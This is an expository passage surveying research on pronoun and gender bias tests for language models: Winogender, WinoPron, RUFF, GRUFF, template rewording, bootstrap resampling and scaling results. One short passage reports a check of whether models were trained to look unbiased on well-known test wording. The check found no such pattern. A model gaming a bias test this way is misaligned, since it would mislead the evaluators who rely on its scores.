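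For example, a researcher could invent 110 titles and assign ten to each share of "she" sentences from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each title would appear in 20 training sentences that make clear whom the pronoun refers to. A title with a share of 30% would have exactly 6 sentences with "she" and 14 with "he", which would avoid the random error in Schröder and colleagues' shares. Over eleven training runs, each title would have every share once, so any gender suggested by its sound would cancel out. The test sentences would use different templates from the training sentences.

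The curve would show how much bias a test can miss. Suppose the made-up points system from the Winogender section picks the morvist when the total is above zero, and "she" now subtracts 5 × (0.5 − s) points, where s is the share of women in the training data.

| Share of women in training | Points subtracted for "she" | Total with a weak clue (+1.5) | Total with a strong clue (+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
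| 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The bias doubles between the last two rows. The system answers correctly in every row with the strong clue, but with the weak clue it starts making errors when the share falls below 20%. Rudinger and colleagues warned that a biased system can pass Winogender, and a curve like this could show how much bias a system can have and still pass.

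The result at 50% would also measure the masculine default, since the training sentences favour neither gender. The slope would show how sensitive the test is, and a bend near the ends could reveal the kind of overshoot that Kaneko and colleagues found. Repeating the experiment with 1, 5 or 100 sentences per title would show whether the number of sentences matters as well as their gender split.

### Fine-tuned bias may behave differently

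A bias added by fine-tuning may not behave like one acquired in pretraining. A model learns about nurses from news reports, novels and obituaries that also contain women's names and descriptions of the work, whereas it would learn about morvists from 20 short sentences. A test might detect one kind of association and miss the other, so a curve based on fine-tuned models could be wrong for ordinary ones. Similarly, the embedding scores that did badly in Schröder and colleagues' experiment might do better on a bias from pretraining.

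There is evidence that later training doesn't simply overwrite what a model learned earlier. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared four versions of OLMo 3, taken after pretraining and after each of three later stages. Without stating a gender, they prompted each version to write stories about people in 15 occupations, 9,600 stories in all, and used another model to identify each main character's gender.

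Each stage made women more common. After the last stage, the odds that a character was a woman were 3.14 times those in the pretrained model. If half of the pretrained model's characters were women, the new share would be 3.14 / (3.14 + 1), or 76%. If 1% of its carpenters were women, the new share would be only about 3%. The differences between occupations largely remained, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women.

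The models also didn't simply copy the proportions in the new text. In the data for the first later stage, feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Yet the odds of a woman rose to 2.31 times the pretrained level. The prompts could explain part of that first rise, because the pretrained model had to continue a first-person description while the others received instructions. They can't explain the later rises. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the new text consisted entirely of sentences about jobs, and BERT's predictions followed the proportions in that text.

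### Small models as stand-ins

The most direct solution is to include the invented titles in pretraining, but pretraining BERT takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) investigated whether models that take much less computation to train could replace BERT in research on bias. BabyLMs learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. The one the researchers recommend takes about 30 GPU-hours.

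They applied the same bias-reduction methods to BERT and two BabyLMs, then compared how bias and language ability changed. The changes in the BabyLM with less training correlated with those in BERT at 0.981. For the other BabyLM, which had trained for far longer, the correlation was only 0.796, perhaps because it had overfitted its small training corpus.

The canonical correlation of 0.981 probably overstates the similarity. It combines the changes in bias and ability using the weights that make the correlation highest, which can produce a high value partly by chance when so few methods are compared.

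A separate experiment gives better support for using these models in controlled training. Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word and pretrained the low-compute model from scratch. The model was clearly less biased than when trained on the original text. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced ability by about as much as adding the swapped copies, but reduced bias only slightly, so the swapping itself accounted for most of the reduction in bias. Repeating the swapped training from four random starting points gave similar results.

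The bias scores came from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which measure whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences to anti-stereotypical ones. None of the experiments tested coreference. Trhlik and colleagues say BabyLMs don't understand language and the world well enough for more advanced tests. That is a serious problem for testing them on WinoBias's Type 1 sentences, which require knowledge of the world.

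BabyLMs are therefore a reasonable choice for measuring how pronoun probabilities change with the training share. Eleven pretraining runs at 30 GPU-hours each would take 330 GPU-hours, less than pretraining BERT once. Before using a BabyLM to test coreference, a researcher would have to show that it can resolve the same sentences without gender cues. Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming any promising result on larger models, which Nadkarni and colleagues' method could make possible without pretraining from scratch. A researcher could put the sentences about invented jobs into one batch of a larger model's pretraining text and resume training from the last saved copy.

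## WinoPron and GRUFF: corrected templates and more pronoun forms

The reliability of a dose-response curve depends on its test sentences, and some of Winogender's have faults. Blodgett and colleagues had pointed to problems such as participants with gender associations of their own. Gautam and colleagues focused instead on how the templates were built. They created WinoPron by correcting the mistakes they found and adding pronouns that Winogender had left out.

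### What needed fixing

English pronouns change form with their role in the sentence. "He" is nominative (the subject), "him" is accusative (the object) and "his" is possessive. Winogender treats these forms as equivalent, but 89 of its 120 templates have a nominative slot, 27 have a possessive one and 4 have an accusative one. With so few accusative templates, Winogender can hardly show whether systems handle "him" differently from "he".

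Some templates also break the rule that the two sentences of a pair should be identical up to the pronoun. The counselor's pair is an example:

*The counselor disclosed to the patient that [pronoun] was professionally mandated to report certain issues.*

*The patient disclosed to the counselor that [pronoun] had a history of substance abuse.*

In both sentences, the pronoun refers to the person mentioned first, who is the counselor in one and the patient in the other. A program that always picks the person mentioned first gets both right without using the end of the sentence.

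Another fault in the counselor's first sentence is that "was" has to become "were" with singular "they". 17% of the templates need changes to work with "they". If a system does worse on "they" in such a sentence, the cause could be the pronoun or the new verb. The templates also had typographical errors.

The repaired pair is:

*The counselor told the patient that [pronoun] had a professional duty to report certain issues.*

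*The counselor told the patient that [pronoun] did not have to pay out of pocket for the sessions.*

Always picking the first person now gets exactly one of the two right, and "had" and "did" go with any pronoun.

WinoPron has a pair like this for each of the 60 occupations and each of the three forms, which makes 360 templates. Each template is filled once from each of four pronoun sets: he/him/his, she/her/her, they/them/their and xe/xem/xyr. "Xe" is a neopronoun, a newly coined pronoun that some people use instead of the traditional ones. The total is 360 × 4 = 1,440 sentences.

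A computer program checked that the sentences in each pair had the same wording up to the pronoun. The two researchers who wrote the sentences also checked the answers, and another annotator found a single correct answer in 98.2% of the sentences. This check was less thorough than Winogender's, which used ten outside judges per sentence.

### "Him" is harder than "he"

Gautam and colleagues tested nine models. LingMess and CAW-coref are supervised coreference systems, meaning they were trained on texts with marked coreference links. SpanBERT, tested in two sizes, is a variant of BERT with additional coreference training. FLAN-T5, tested in five sizes, is a general language model from Google that can answer questions such as whom "she" refers to. The table gives F1 scores for five of the nine models.

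| System | Winogender | WinoPron | Nominative | Accusative | Possessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 67.4 |
| CAW-coref | 81.3 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| SpanBERT (large) | 82.0 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 59.5 | 73.6 |
| FLAN-T5 (XL) | 97.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 | 82.5 | 89.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (XXL) | 97.5 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 79.1 | 90.7 |

All nine systems scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by 10 points on average. The corrections to faulty templates probably explain only part of this drop. On nominative pronouns alone, the largest FLAN-T5 model scored 96.7, almost the same as on Winogender. Most of its loss came from the pronoun forms that Winogender rarely used.

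Every model did worst on accusative pronouns. The researchers suggest this is partly because "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text. They also say the cause could be something peculiar to their sentences, which is plausible because accusative templates were particularly difficult to write and can sound awkward. In one, a counselor and a patient agree on biweekly sessions "for him to be able to afford it".

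WinoBias also suggests that accusative pronouns need not be hard to resolve when the grammar helps identify the referent. The neural system did better on Type 2 sentences, which often contain accusative pronouns, than on Type 1 sentences.

### Can the system resolve the pronoun at all?

A system may fail on a sentence about a counselor because it associates counselors with one gender, or because it can't do the task. To help tell these apart, WinoPron includes simpler versions of its sentences that mention only one person. If a system can't link "xe" to the only person mentioned, it has trouble with the pronoun itself, regardless of which gender it associates with the job.

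| System | "He" set | "She" set | "They" set | "Xe" set | "He" set, one person | "Xe" set, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 | 92.7 | 2.2 |
| CAW-coref | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 | 94.3 | 27.3 |
| SpanBERT (large) | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 85.6 | 88.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (XL) | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 69.4 |

LingMess found only 1.1% of the links for "xe" in the one-person sentences. It apparently doesn't recognise the word as a pronoun, so its score of 8.5 on the two-person sentences is not evidence of bias about occupations. SpanBERT handles "xe" well when there is one person, so its errors with two people must have a cause other than failing to recognise the pronoun.

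SpanBERT (large) scored 99.3 on one-person sentences with nominative pronouns and 97.1 on those with possessive pronouns, but 67.5 on those with accusative pronouns. These sentences mention no second person, so the difficulty with accusative pronouns can't come entirely from choosing between people.

This check works less well for FLAN-T5. Some prompts listed two people as possible answers even when the sentence mentioned only one, which lowered the model's scores on one-person sentences.

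Another check is how often a system gets both sentences of a pair right with the same pronoun. Guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. SpanBERT (base), the smaller version, managed 24.3%, although it found the right person in 61.1% of individual sentences. The share of pairs in which it got exactly one sentence right must therefore have been about

2 × (61.1% − 24.3%) = 73.6%

Since this model nearly always linked the pronoun to someone, it must have picked the same person both times in most of those pairs, regardless of the ending. That could be due to bias or a tendency to pick whoever is mentioned first.

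### A measure of bias for any pronoun

Gautam and colleagues propose a measure that counts a failure as bias only if the system has solved the same pair of sentences with a different pronoun. For a pronoun form p, such as "she", it can be written as

bias(p) = 100% × B(p) / A(p)

A(p) is the number of template pairs that the system solves with at least one pronoun set and attempts with p, meaning that it links p to one of the two people in each sentence. B(p) is the number of those pairs in which the system links p to the same person in both sentences. The bias is positive if that person is the worker and negative if it is the participant.

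Suppose a system gives these answers for the counselor's pair:

| Pronoun | "Had a professional duty" | "Did not have to pay" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | counselor | patient | solved |
| she | patient | patient | negative bias |
| they | counselor | patient | solved |
| xe | counselor | counselor | positive bias |

The system can solve the pair with "he", so its failure with "she" counts as bias. If 100 pairs qualify for "she", and the system picks the participant in both sentences of 12 pairs and the worker in both sentences of 3, its bias for "she" is 15%.

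This measure doesn't require labour statistics or treat "he" and "she" as opposites. SpanBERT (large), for example, had a positive bias between bakers and "her" without a negative one between bakers and "his".

The measure does not fully separate bias from inability, however. Imagine a system that flips a coin for every sentence. It solves a pair with any one pronoun 25% of the time, so it solves 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of pairs with at least one of the four. It picks the same person twice with "she" in half of all pairs, and in 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of those it solves the pair with some other pronoun. Its bias for "she" would be

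0.5 × 0.58 / 0.68 = 42%

although it has no preference at all. Requiring a system to solve the pair with two or three other pronouns would make the measure stricter.

The researchers applied the measure to both sizes of SpanBERT. The smaller, SpanBERT (base), was more biased, and both had more negative biases than positive ones. Different forms of the same pronoun rarely produced biases about the same occupations. The researchers compared the lists of occupations for each form using the Jaccard index, which is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For "she" and "her" as an object, the index was 0 in both models, so the lists had no occupations in common. SpanBERT (base) had a positive bias between managers and "them" but a negative one between managers and "their".

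Gautam and colleagues conclude that each form has its own biases. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, because changing the form also changes the rest of the sentence, and each occupation has only one pair per form. Two different pairs that both used "she" might overlap just as little. A fair comparison would need several pairs for each form.

### When a second person enters the text

Either "he" or "she" can fill the blank in a Winogender sentence. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, supply a correct answer by using the pronoun earlier in the text. Their test, RUFF, measures pronoun fidelity, which means continuing to use the pronoun that a text has already given someone. A slightly shortened example:

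| Part | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The accountant had just eaten, so her stomach was full. |
| Distractor | The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started early. |
| Task | The accountant was asked about [blank] charges for preparing tax returns. |

The answer is "her". A text can have up to five distractor sentences, all about the same second person, whose pronoun is always different from the first person's. RUFF uses Winogender's occupations and WinoPron's four pronoun sets, and its parts combine into more than 5 million texts. The researchers drew three samples of 2,160 texts for each number of distractors. Guessing randomly among the four pronouns would be right 25% of the time. Two people who tried 600 of the texts were right 99.8% of the time.

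The study covered 37 models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. For most of them, the researchers calculated the probability of the text with each of the four pronouns and counted the most probable pronoun as the model's answer. Without an introduction, the models chose "he", "him" or "his" most often. With an introduction and no distractor, the best model reached 95% accuracy. Accuracy was still significantly higher for the "he" set than for the "she" set, and lower again for "they" and "xe".

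Adding one distractor sentence cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got only 37% right, while MosaicBERT, which is about 500 times smaller, got 87%. BERT-type models use the words on both sides of a blank, which may help them connect the two mentions of the accountant. Llama 2 predicts each word from the ones before it and may give too much weight to recent words.

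RUFF can also help explain a wrong answer. In the example, "their" would be a distraction error, copied from the taxpayer. "His" would be a bias error if the model also picks "his" when given the task sentence alone. If the model picks the distractor's pronoun for the task sentence alone, the two explanations can't be separated, so Gautam and colleagues left those cases out. Distraction and bias together accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors, and distraction was more common in most models. A model that calls a female accountant "he" may therefore have copied the pronoun from someone else in the text, without relying on a stereotype about accountants.

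A high score is harder to interpret, because the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the right answer and a program could score 100% by copying it. When there are no distractors, that pronoun is the only one in the text.

Models trained to reason step by step do somewhat better. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six models with versions that had received further training on solutions generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, mainly in mathematics, code and logic. Across six sets of test data, including WinoPron and RUFF, accuracy rose by an average of 31% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 65.5%). A single distractor still lowered accuracy. Some of the gain came from following instructions better, which most of the original models had not been trained to do. These models date from 2024 and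 early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

### What German does to an English test

RUFF works because "the accountant" can take "he", "she", "they" or "xe". In German, the article and the noun usually have to match the pronoun. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and takes "er" (he), and a female vet is "die Tierärztin" and takes "sie" (she). *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) is a German version of the test with these two patterns and two gender-neutral ones. German has four grammatical cases, so each pronoun appears in four forms.

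They tested four BERT-type models and three that predict the next word, with up to 70 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over texts with zero to five distractors.

| Pronoun | Matching words for "the vet" | Accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| er (masculine) | der Tierarzt | 66.5% | 10.6 |
| sie (feminine) | die Tierärztin | 63.2% | 12.6 |
| xier (neopronoun) | dier Tierarzt\*in | 66.7% | 29.5 |
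| en (neopronoun) | de Tierarzte | 23.5% | 26.1 |

The differences between "er", "sie" and "xier" are not statistically significant, but "en" is clearly worse. The noun does not explain this, because "en" did equally badly with the other gender-neutral noun. Mewes and colleagues suspect that the letters "en" are too common elsewhere in German, where most infinitives end in them, while "xier" is unmistakable.

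In the task sentence "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass [blank] an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that she does not work at weekends), the feminine noun shows which pronoun to use. The models got such sentences almost entirely right without any introduction. They almost never produced a neopronoun unless the text had already used it. Distractors lowered accuracy sharply, even when the noun next to the blank showed the right pronoun. Between 57% and 95% of the errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of distractors.

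Grammatical gender causes a similar problem for a German Winogender. Changing "er" to "sie" would also require changing the article and noun, so the two sentences would no longer be a minimal pair. If the paramedic were feminine and the passenger masculine, "sie" could refer only to the paramedic, and a system could find the answer without understanding CPR. Using two nouns of the same gender would avoid this, but the nouns would already identify both people as men or both as women, so the pronoun would add no information about gender.

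Mewes and colleagues found no significant difference between "er" and "sie" and only weak signs of occupational stereotypes. They conclude that explicit gender marking leads to less stereotyping. But the marking may only reduce the influence of stereotypes on the choice of pronoun. A model could strongly associate vets with men and still write "sie" after "die Tierärztin", because the grammar requires it.

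The errors that did override the noun's gender don't look much like stereotypes either. In the accusative, hairdressers were among the occupations that models most often wrongly treated as masculine, and stockbrokers were among those they most often wrongly treated as feminine. The occupation rankings also didn't correlate significantly between grammatical cases.

### Whether a pronoun shows a person's gender

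Tests of "gender bias" usually take "he" to mean a man and "she" to mean a woman. In the doctoral thesis *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, Gautam (2026) objects that pronouns don't correspond one-to-one to gender. Research on language in society has found that choosing pronouns for others also involves politeness, play and performance. Someone who goes by "they" may be a woman, a man or neither. In German, a pronoun can follow the grammatical gender of a noun instead of the person's gender. For example, "das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter and can take "es" (it).

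Winogender assumes that pronouns indicate gender when it compares how a system treats "he" and "she" with the shares of men and women in each job. Those statistics have no figures for people who use "they" or "xe", so the comparison can't be extended to them. WinoPron therefore calls what it measures "pronominal bias" and asks researchers who infer gender from pronouns to justify doing so.

Despite the objection, a pronoun swap still shows that a system is sensitive to the pronoun. Saying that the system treats women worse also assumes that "she" usually refers to a woman. That is true of most English text, so the claim is reasonable on average, though it leaves out women who use other pronouns.

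How well the term "gender bias" fits also depends on the result. In the 2018 tests, systems linked "she" more readily to occupations with more women, and this pattern across 60 jobs would be hard to explain as quirks of individual words. But if a model tends to link "them" to managers and tends not to link "their" to managers, the difference comes from the form of the word or the rest of the sentence, since both forms give the same information about the person's gender.

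## How rewording the templates changes the measured bias

Gautam and colleagues rewrote Winogender's sentences to correct mistakes. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) changed the sentences to test whether a bias score depends on wording that has nothing to do with gender. Replacing "future payments" with "upcoming payments", for example, doesn't change whom the pronoun refers to, so the score should stay about the same.

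### Seven ways to reword a sentence

The study compares the original Winogender with seven reworded versions. In this template, the pronoun refers to the client:

*The engineer informed the client that [pronoun] would need to make all future payments on time.*

| Change | Reworded part |
|---|---|
| Clause after the occupation | The engineer, who just returned from the beach, |
| Clause after the participant | the client, who just returned from the beach, |
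| Adjective before the occupation | The cruel engineer |
| Adjective after the occupation | The engineer, who was cruel, |
| Adjective before the participant | the wise client |
| Adjective after the participant | the client, who was wise, |
| Synonym | all upcoming payments |

Selvam and colleagues used five clauses and 33 adjectives, and chose the synonyms by hand for all 120 templates.

The clauses and synonyms are cleaner tests than the adjectives, some of which, such as "beautiful", "gentle" and "strong", have gender associations of their own. An adjective can also interfere with the clue. In one template, a customer leaves a bartender a big tip because he or she "was feeling generous", and calling the customer greedy would make that harder to follow. The paper reports no check of the new sentences with human readers.

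### Scores for five systems

The score is the percentage of pairs in which a system links "he" and "she" to different people. The tests covered two coreference systems, one built on SpanBERT and the other on Longformer (a language model for long documents), and three sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that had to choose between the two people.

| Version | SpanBERT | Longformer | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large |
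|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Clause after occupation | 4.5% | 10.1% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 23.5% |
| Clause after participant | 10.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Adjective before occupation | 8.2% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| Adjective after occupation | 4.9% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% |
| Adjective before participant | 6.0% | 10.8% | 5.7% | 13.8% | 18.5% |
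| Adjective after participant | 8.5% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 12.1% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% |

Adding a clause after the participant nearly doubled SpanBERT's score, but adding it after the occupation lowered the score. An adjective before the occupation raised SpanBERT's score by 2.4 points but lowered Longformer's by 2.3.

The paper's text says that the large UnifiedQA model showed 10% less bias when an adjective followed the occupation, but its results table shows a rise of 10 points. The table is probably right, since a clause in the same position raised the score by 8 points.

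The table also shows SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA model tied on the original sentences, with 14 changed answers in 240 pairs each, although the text describes SpanBERT as less biased on those sentences and more biased on some reworded ones. Other model comparisons show clearer reversals. SpanBERT scored lower than Longformer on the original sentences but higher when a clause followed the participant. The base UnifiedQA model scored slightly higher than the large one on the original sentences but far lower when a clause or adjective followed the occupation.

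Rewording the templates can lower the bias score without reducing the bias, because the system may use a new shortcut, such as always picking the person described as wise or cruel.

Selvam and colleagues found a larger reversal in a test where a model decides whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies "The man bought a bagel". The unbiased answer is neutral, because the first sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. One system answered neutral 41.6% of the time and another 15.3%. With "did not buy" in both sentences, the first system's figure fell to 13.4% and the second's rose to 20.0%.

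Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, got similar results on this test and three others. In one of those three, they measured the percentage of positive traits that a model derived from BERT associated more with men than with women. It was 22% with the template "[person] is [trait]", 67% with "was" in place of "is", and 6% with "can be described as". Such percentages can exaggerate a small shift, because a trait associated only very slightly more with men counts as much as one associated much more with them.

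### Templates compared with sentences from Wikipedia

Instead of rewording templates, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, took sentences about 893 professions from Wikipedia. They shortened each sentence and added a word that a pronoun could follow, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". They compared these prompts with short templates such as "The silversmith said that".

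The researchers measured how likely GPT-2 was to continue with "he" or "she", which is not a test of coreference. The table gives the average absolute difference between the two probabilities.

| GPT-2 version | Wikipedia prompts | Templates | Templates with "person" instead of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.051 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Medium | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
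| Large | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.131 |

The difference was about three to five times as large with templates. But more than half of it remained when "person" replaced the job title, so a masculine default probably accounted for much of what the templates measured.

The comparison has a weakness, which shows up in the results for individual templates:

| Template | P(he) and P(she), difference | P(he) / P(she) |
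|---|---|---|
| The [job] said that | 0.064 | 2.6 |
| The [job] ate because | 0.198 | 2.6 |
| The [job] yelled that | 0.100 | 2.3 |
| The [job] yelled because | 0.136 | 2.2 |
| The [job] cried because | 0.083 | 1.5 |
| The [job] drove because | 0.266 | 4.0 |

Alnegheimish and colleagues report more bias in templates that end in "because" than in those that end in "that". If bias is measured as the difference between the probabilities of male and female pronouns, "ate because" is three times as biased as "said that", but if it is measured as their ratio, the two are equally biased. Pronouns of either gender are more likely after "because", which makes the difference larger.

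The same thing could explain part of the Wikipedia result, since many words other than pronouns can follow "where". The paper gives no ratios for the Wikipedia prompts, so it is hard to say how much it explains. The choice of verb matters by either measure, as "cried" and "drove" show. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against calling one kind of prompt more accurate than the other.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) also found smaller effects with more natural wording. The study used a language model to paraphrase pairs of template sentences that differed in a demographic word, then measured how far apart the tested models represented the two versions. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8 standard deviations. A simple classifier could still tell the versions apart almost perfectly, so the model still represented them differently after paraphrasing.

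### Resampling templates as well as occupations

If wording matters this much, a test with many sentences but few templates is less precise than its sentence count suggests, because sentences that share a template's wording tend to produce the same errors.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A test puts 40 occupations into each of 10 templates, which makes 400 pairs. In two templates the clue is weak, and the system's answer changes with the pronoun for 16 of the 40 occupations. In the other eight it never changes. The score is 32 / 400 = 8%. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

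1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 2.7 points

and the confidence interval would run from 5.3% to 10.7%.

But another researcher might have written no templates with weak clues, or five. To account for this, a method called the bootstrap draws ten templates at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. Each weak template in a draw adds 4 points. About 11% of draws contain no weak template and score 0%, while a few contain five and score 20%. The new confidence interval is the middle 95% of the scores, which runs from 0% to 20%.

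The bootstrap should also resample the occupations, because a different list of jobs could change the score. In this example, that hardly widens the interval, since nearly all the variation is between templates. In Rudinger and colleagues' test, each occupation has its own two templates, so drawing an occupation with all its sentences resamples the templates too. The morvist test uses the same templates for every title, so it would need separate draws for titles and templates.

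The reversals are also less surprising given that the original ranking of SpanBERT and Longformer was uncertain. The two systems differed by 3.3 points on the original Winogender sentences. Even if all 240 pairs were independent and the two systems' errors unrelated, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.7 points.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show in *The MultiBERTs* how much resampling can change Winogender results. They trained BERT 25 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the training text, and built coreference systems on the resulting models. The correlation between the systems' occupation scores and employment shares ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on which BERT the system used.

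They then tried to reduce this correlation by training on text with randomly swapped pronouns. Using this text from the start of training gave an average correlation of 0.19, and adding it at the end gave 0.26. The p-value is the share of bootstrap draws in which using it from the start did not give the lower correlation.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| BERT models only | 0.005 |
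| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the models would have shown a clear advantage for training from the start, but the evidence is weak when both sources of variation are included. Adding swapped text to the original models lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and the evidence for this effect remained strong with both sources included (p = 0.001).

### Whether the ranking survives

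A score that varies with the wording could still rank systems correctly. In Selvam and colleagues' results, the two larger UnifiedQA models had the highest scores in all eight versions. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* added mistakes in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling to WinoBias sentences, at rates of up to 30%. The gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical accuracy rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points for the least biased of five models and from 29.2 to 34.4 for the most biased, but the order of the five was the same at every error rate.

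The largest study of the effect of rewording measured accuracy, not bias. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models paraphrased questions from six general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Most models did worse than on the original questions, but their ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.9 for every test, so roughly 95% or more of the pairs of models kept their order. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so many pairs were too far apart for paraphrasing to reverse their order.

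Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 models on questions about gender stereotypes from the BBQ test. They used nine prompt formats, which differed in the instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. They measured bias as accuracy on questions with a stereotypical answer minus accuracy on those with an anti-stereotypical one. Changing the format moved a single model's score by 13 to 34 points and changed the ranking of the models.

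When the prompt included four solved examples, the variation fell to between 6 and 21 points. But the models' average scores then ranged only from about 0 to 12, so the format could still matter more than the choice of model.

The reply therefore holds for large differences between systems, such as those between the small and large UnifiedQA models. For smaller differences, averaging over many wordings helps if the effects of wording are random, but it doesn't settle the ranking if a certain wording affects one system much more than another. For example, the large UnifiedQA model looks far worse than the base model in sentences with a description after the occupation, but about the same in the original sentences. Which model has the higher average depends on how many sentences of each kind the test includes.

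### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Selvam and colleagues' full set of changes on language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which used Winogender to test reward models. These models score possible answers during the training of a chatbot, and in this test they scored the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence.

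Adding the instruction "Complete the following sentence" changed which version a model preferred in 9% to 32% of pairs. Skywork-8B preferred "she" in 27% of pairs without the instruction and 39% with it. ArmoRM-8B went from 51% to 41%, so it looked neutral without the instruction but leaned towards "he" with it.

Some of the changes seen after rewording were noise. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same sentences in batches of a different size, which should make no difference, 2% to 20% of the preferences changed. A study of rewording needs this kind of repeat to show how much preferences change without any rewording.

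Measured bias can depend on the question put to a model as well as on the test sentence. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six language models for the first word, or the first "gendered pronoun", that came to mind for traits such as long hair. Across this and other tasks, prompts that mentioned gender or looked like a test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Some change is unsurprising, because asking for a pronoun differs slightly from asking for a word. But when Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the results also shifted, and some reversed.

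One possible explanation is that developers train models to do well on well-known tests. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in a test of geographic bias, in which models rate the people of different places on qualities such as intelligence. If a model had learned to look unbiased on the published wording, it should show more bias when the wording changes. The researchers tried four new versions on two models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and found no such pattern. GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate changed most. When they reversed the rating scale, its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% for places identified by their coordinates, so a bias score based only on the remaining answers would cover less than half of those questions.

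## Large language models as test takers and test writers

The programs that researchers tested in 2018 only resolved coreference. A large language model can also translate, summarise and write code, and in 2020 developers began to use Winogender as one of many tests of a new model.

### Winogender scores from GPT-3 to Chinchilla

OpenAI's GPT-3 was one of the early large language models to be tested this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, chose the right person in 64.17% of the sentences, more than any smaller version. When the right answer was the person identified by occupation, most of the smaller versions did better with masculine pronouns than with feminine ones.

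*Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested DeepMind's Gopher models, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on Winogender. Accuracy rose with model size but stayed considerably lower on "gotcha" sentences, where the stereotype points to the wrong person. The paper also measured how likely the models were to continue "The [occupation] was a" with masculine or feminine words. By that measure, bias didn't consistently rise or fall with size, and replacing "was" with "is" changed the result.

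DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but learned from more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives scores for both:

| Winogender sentences | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.4% | 78.3% |
| Neutral pronoun | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| "She", not a gotcha | 75.8% | 82.5% |
| "She", gotcha | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| "He", not a gotcha | 76.7% | 80.0% |
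| "He", gotcha | 59.2% | 62.5% |

The bias gap is accuracy on the other sentences minus accuracy on gotchas. With "she", it fell from 9.1 points to 5.8 in Chinchilla. With "he", it was 17.5 points in both models, so Chinchilla was more accurate overall, but the stereotype lowered its accuracy just as much. Each gotcha figure comes from 120 sentences, so each gap has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points. The gap with "he" is probably real, but the improvement with "she" could easily be due to chance.

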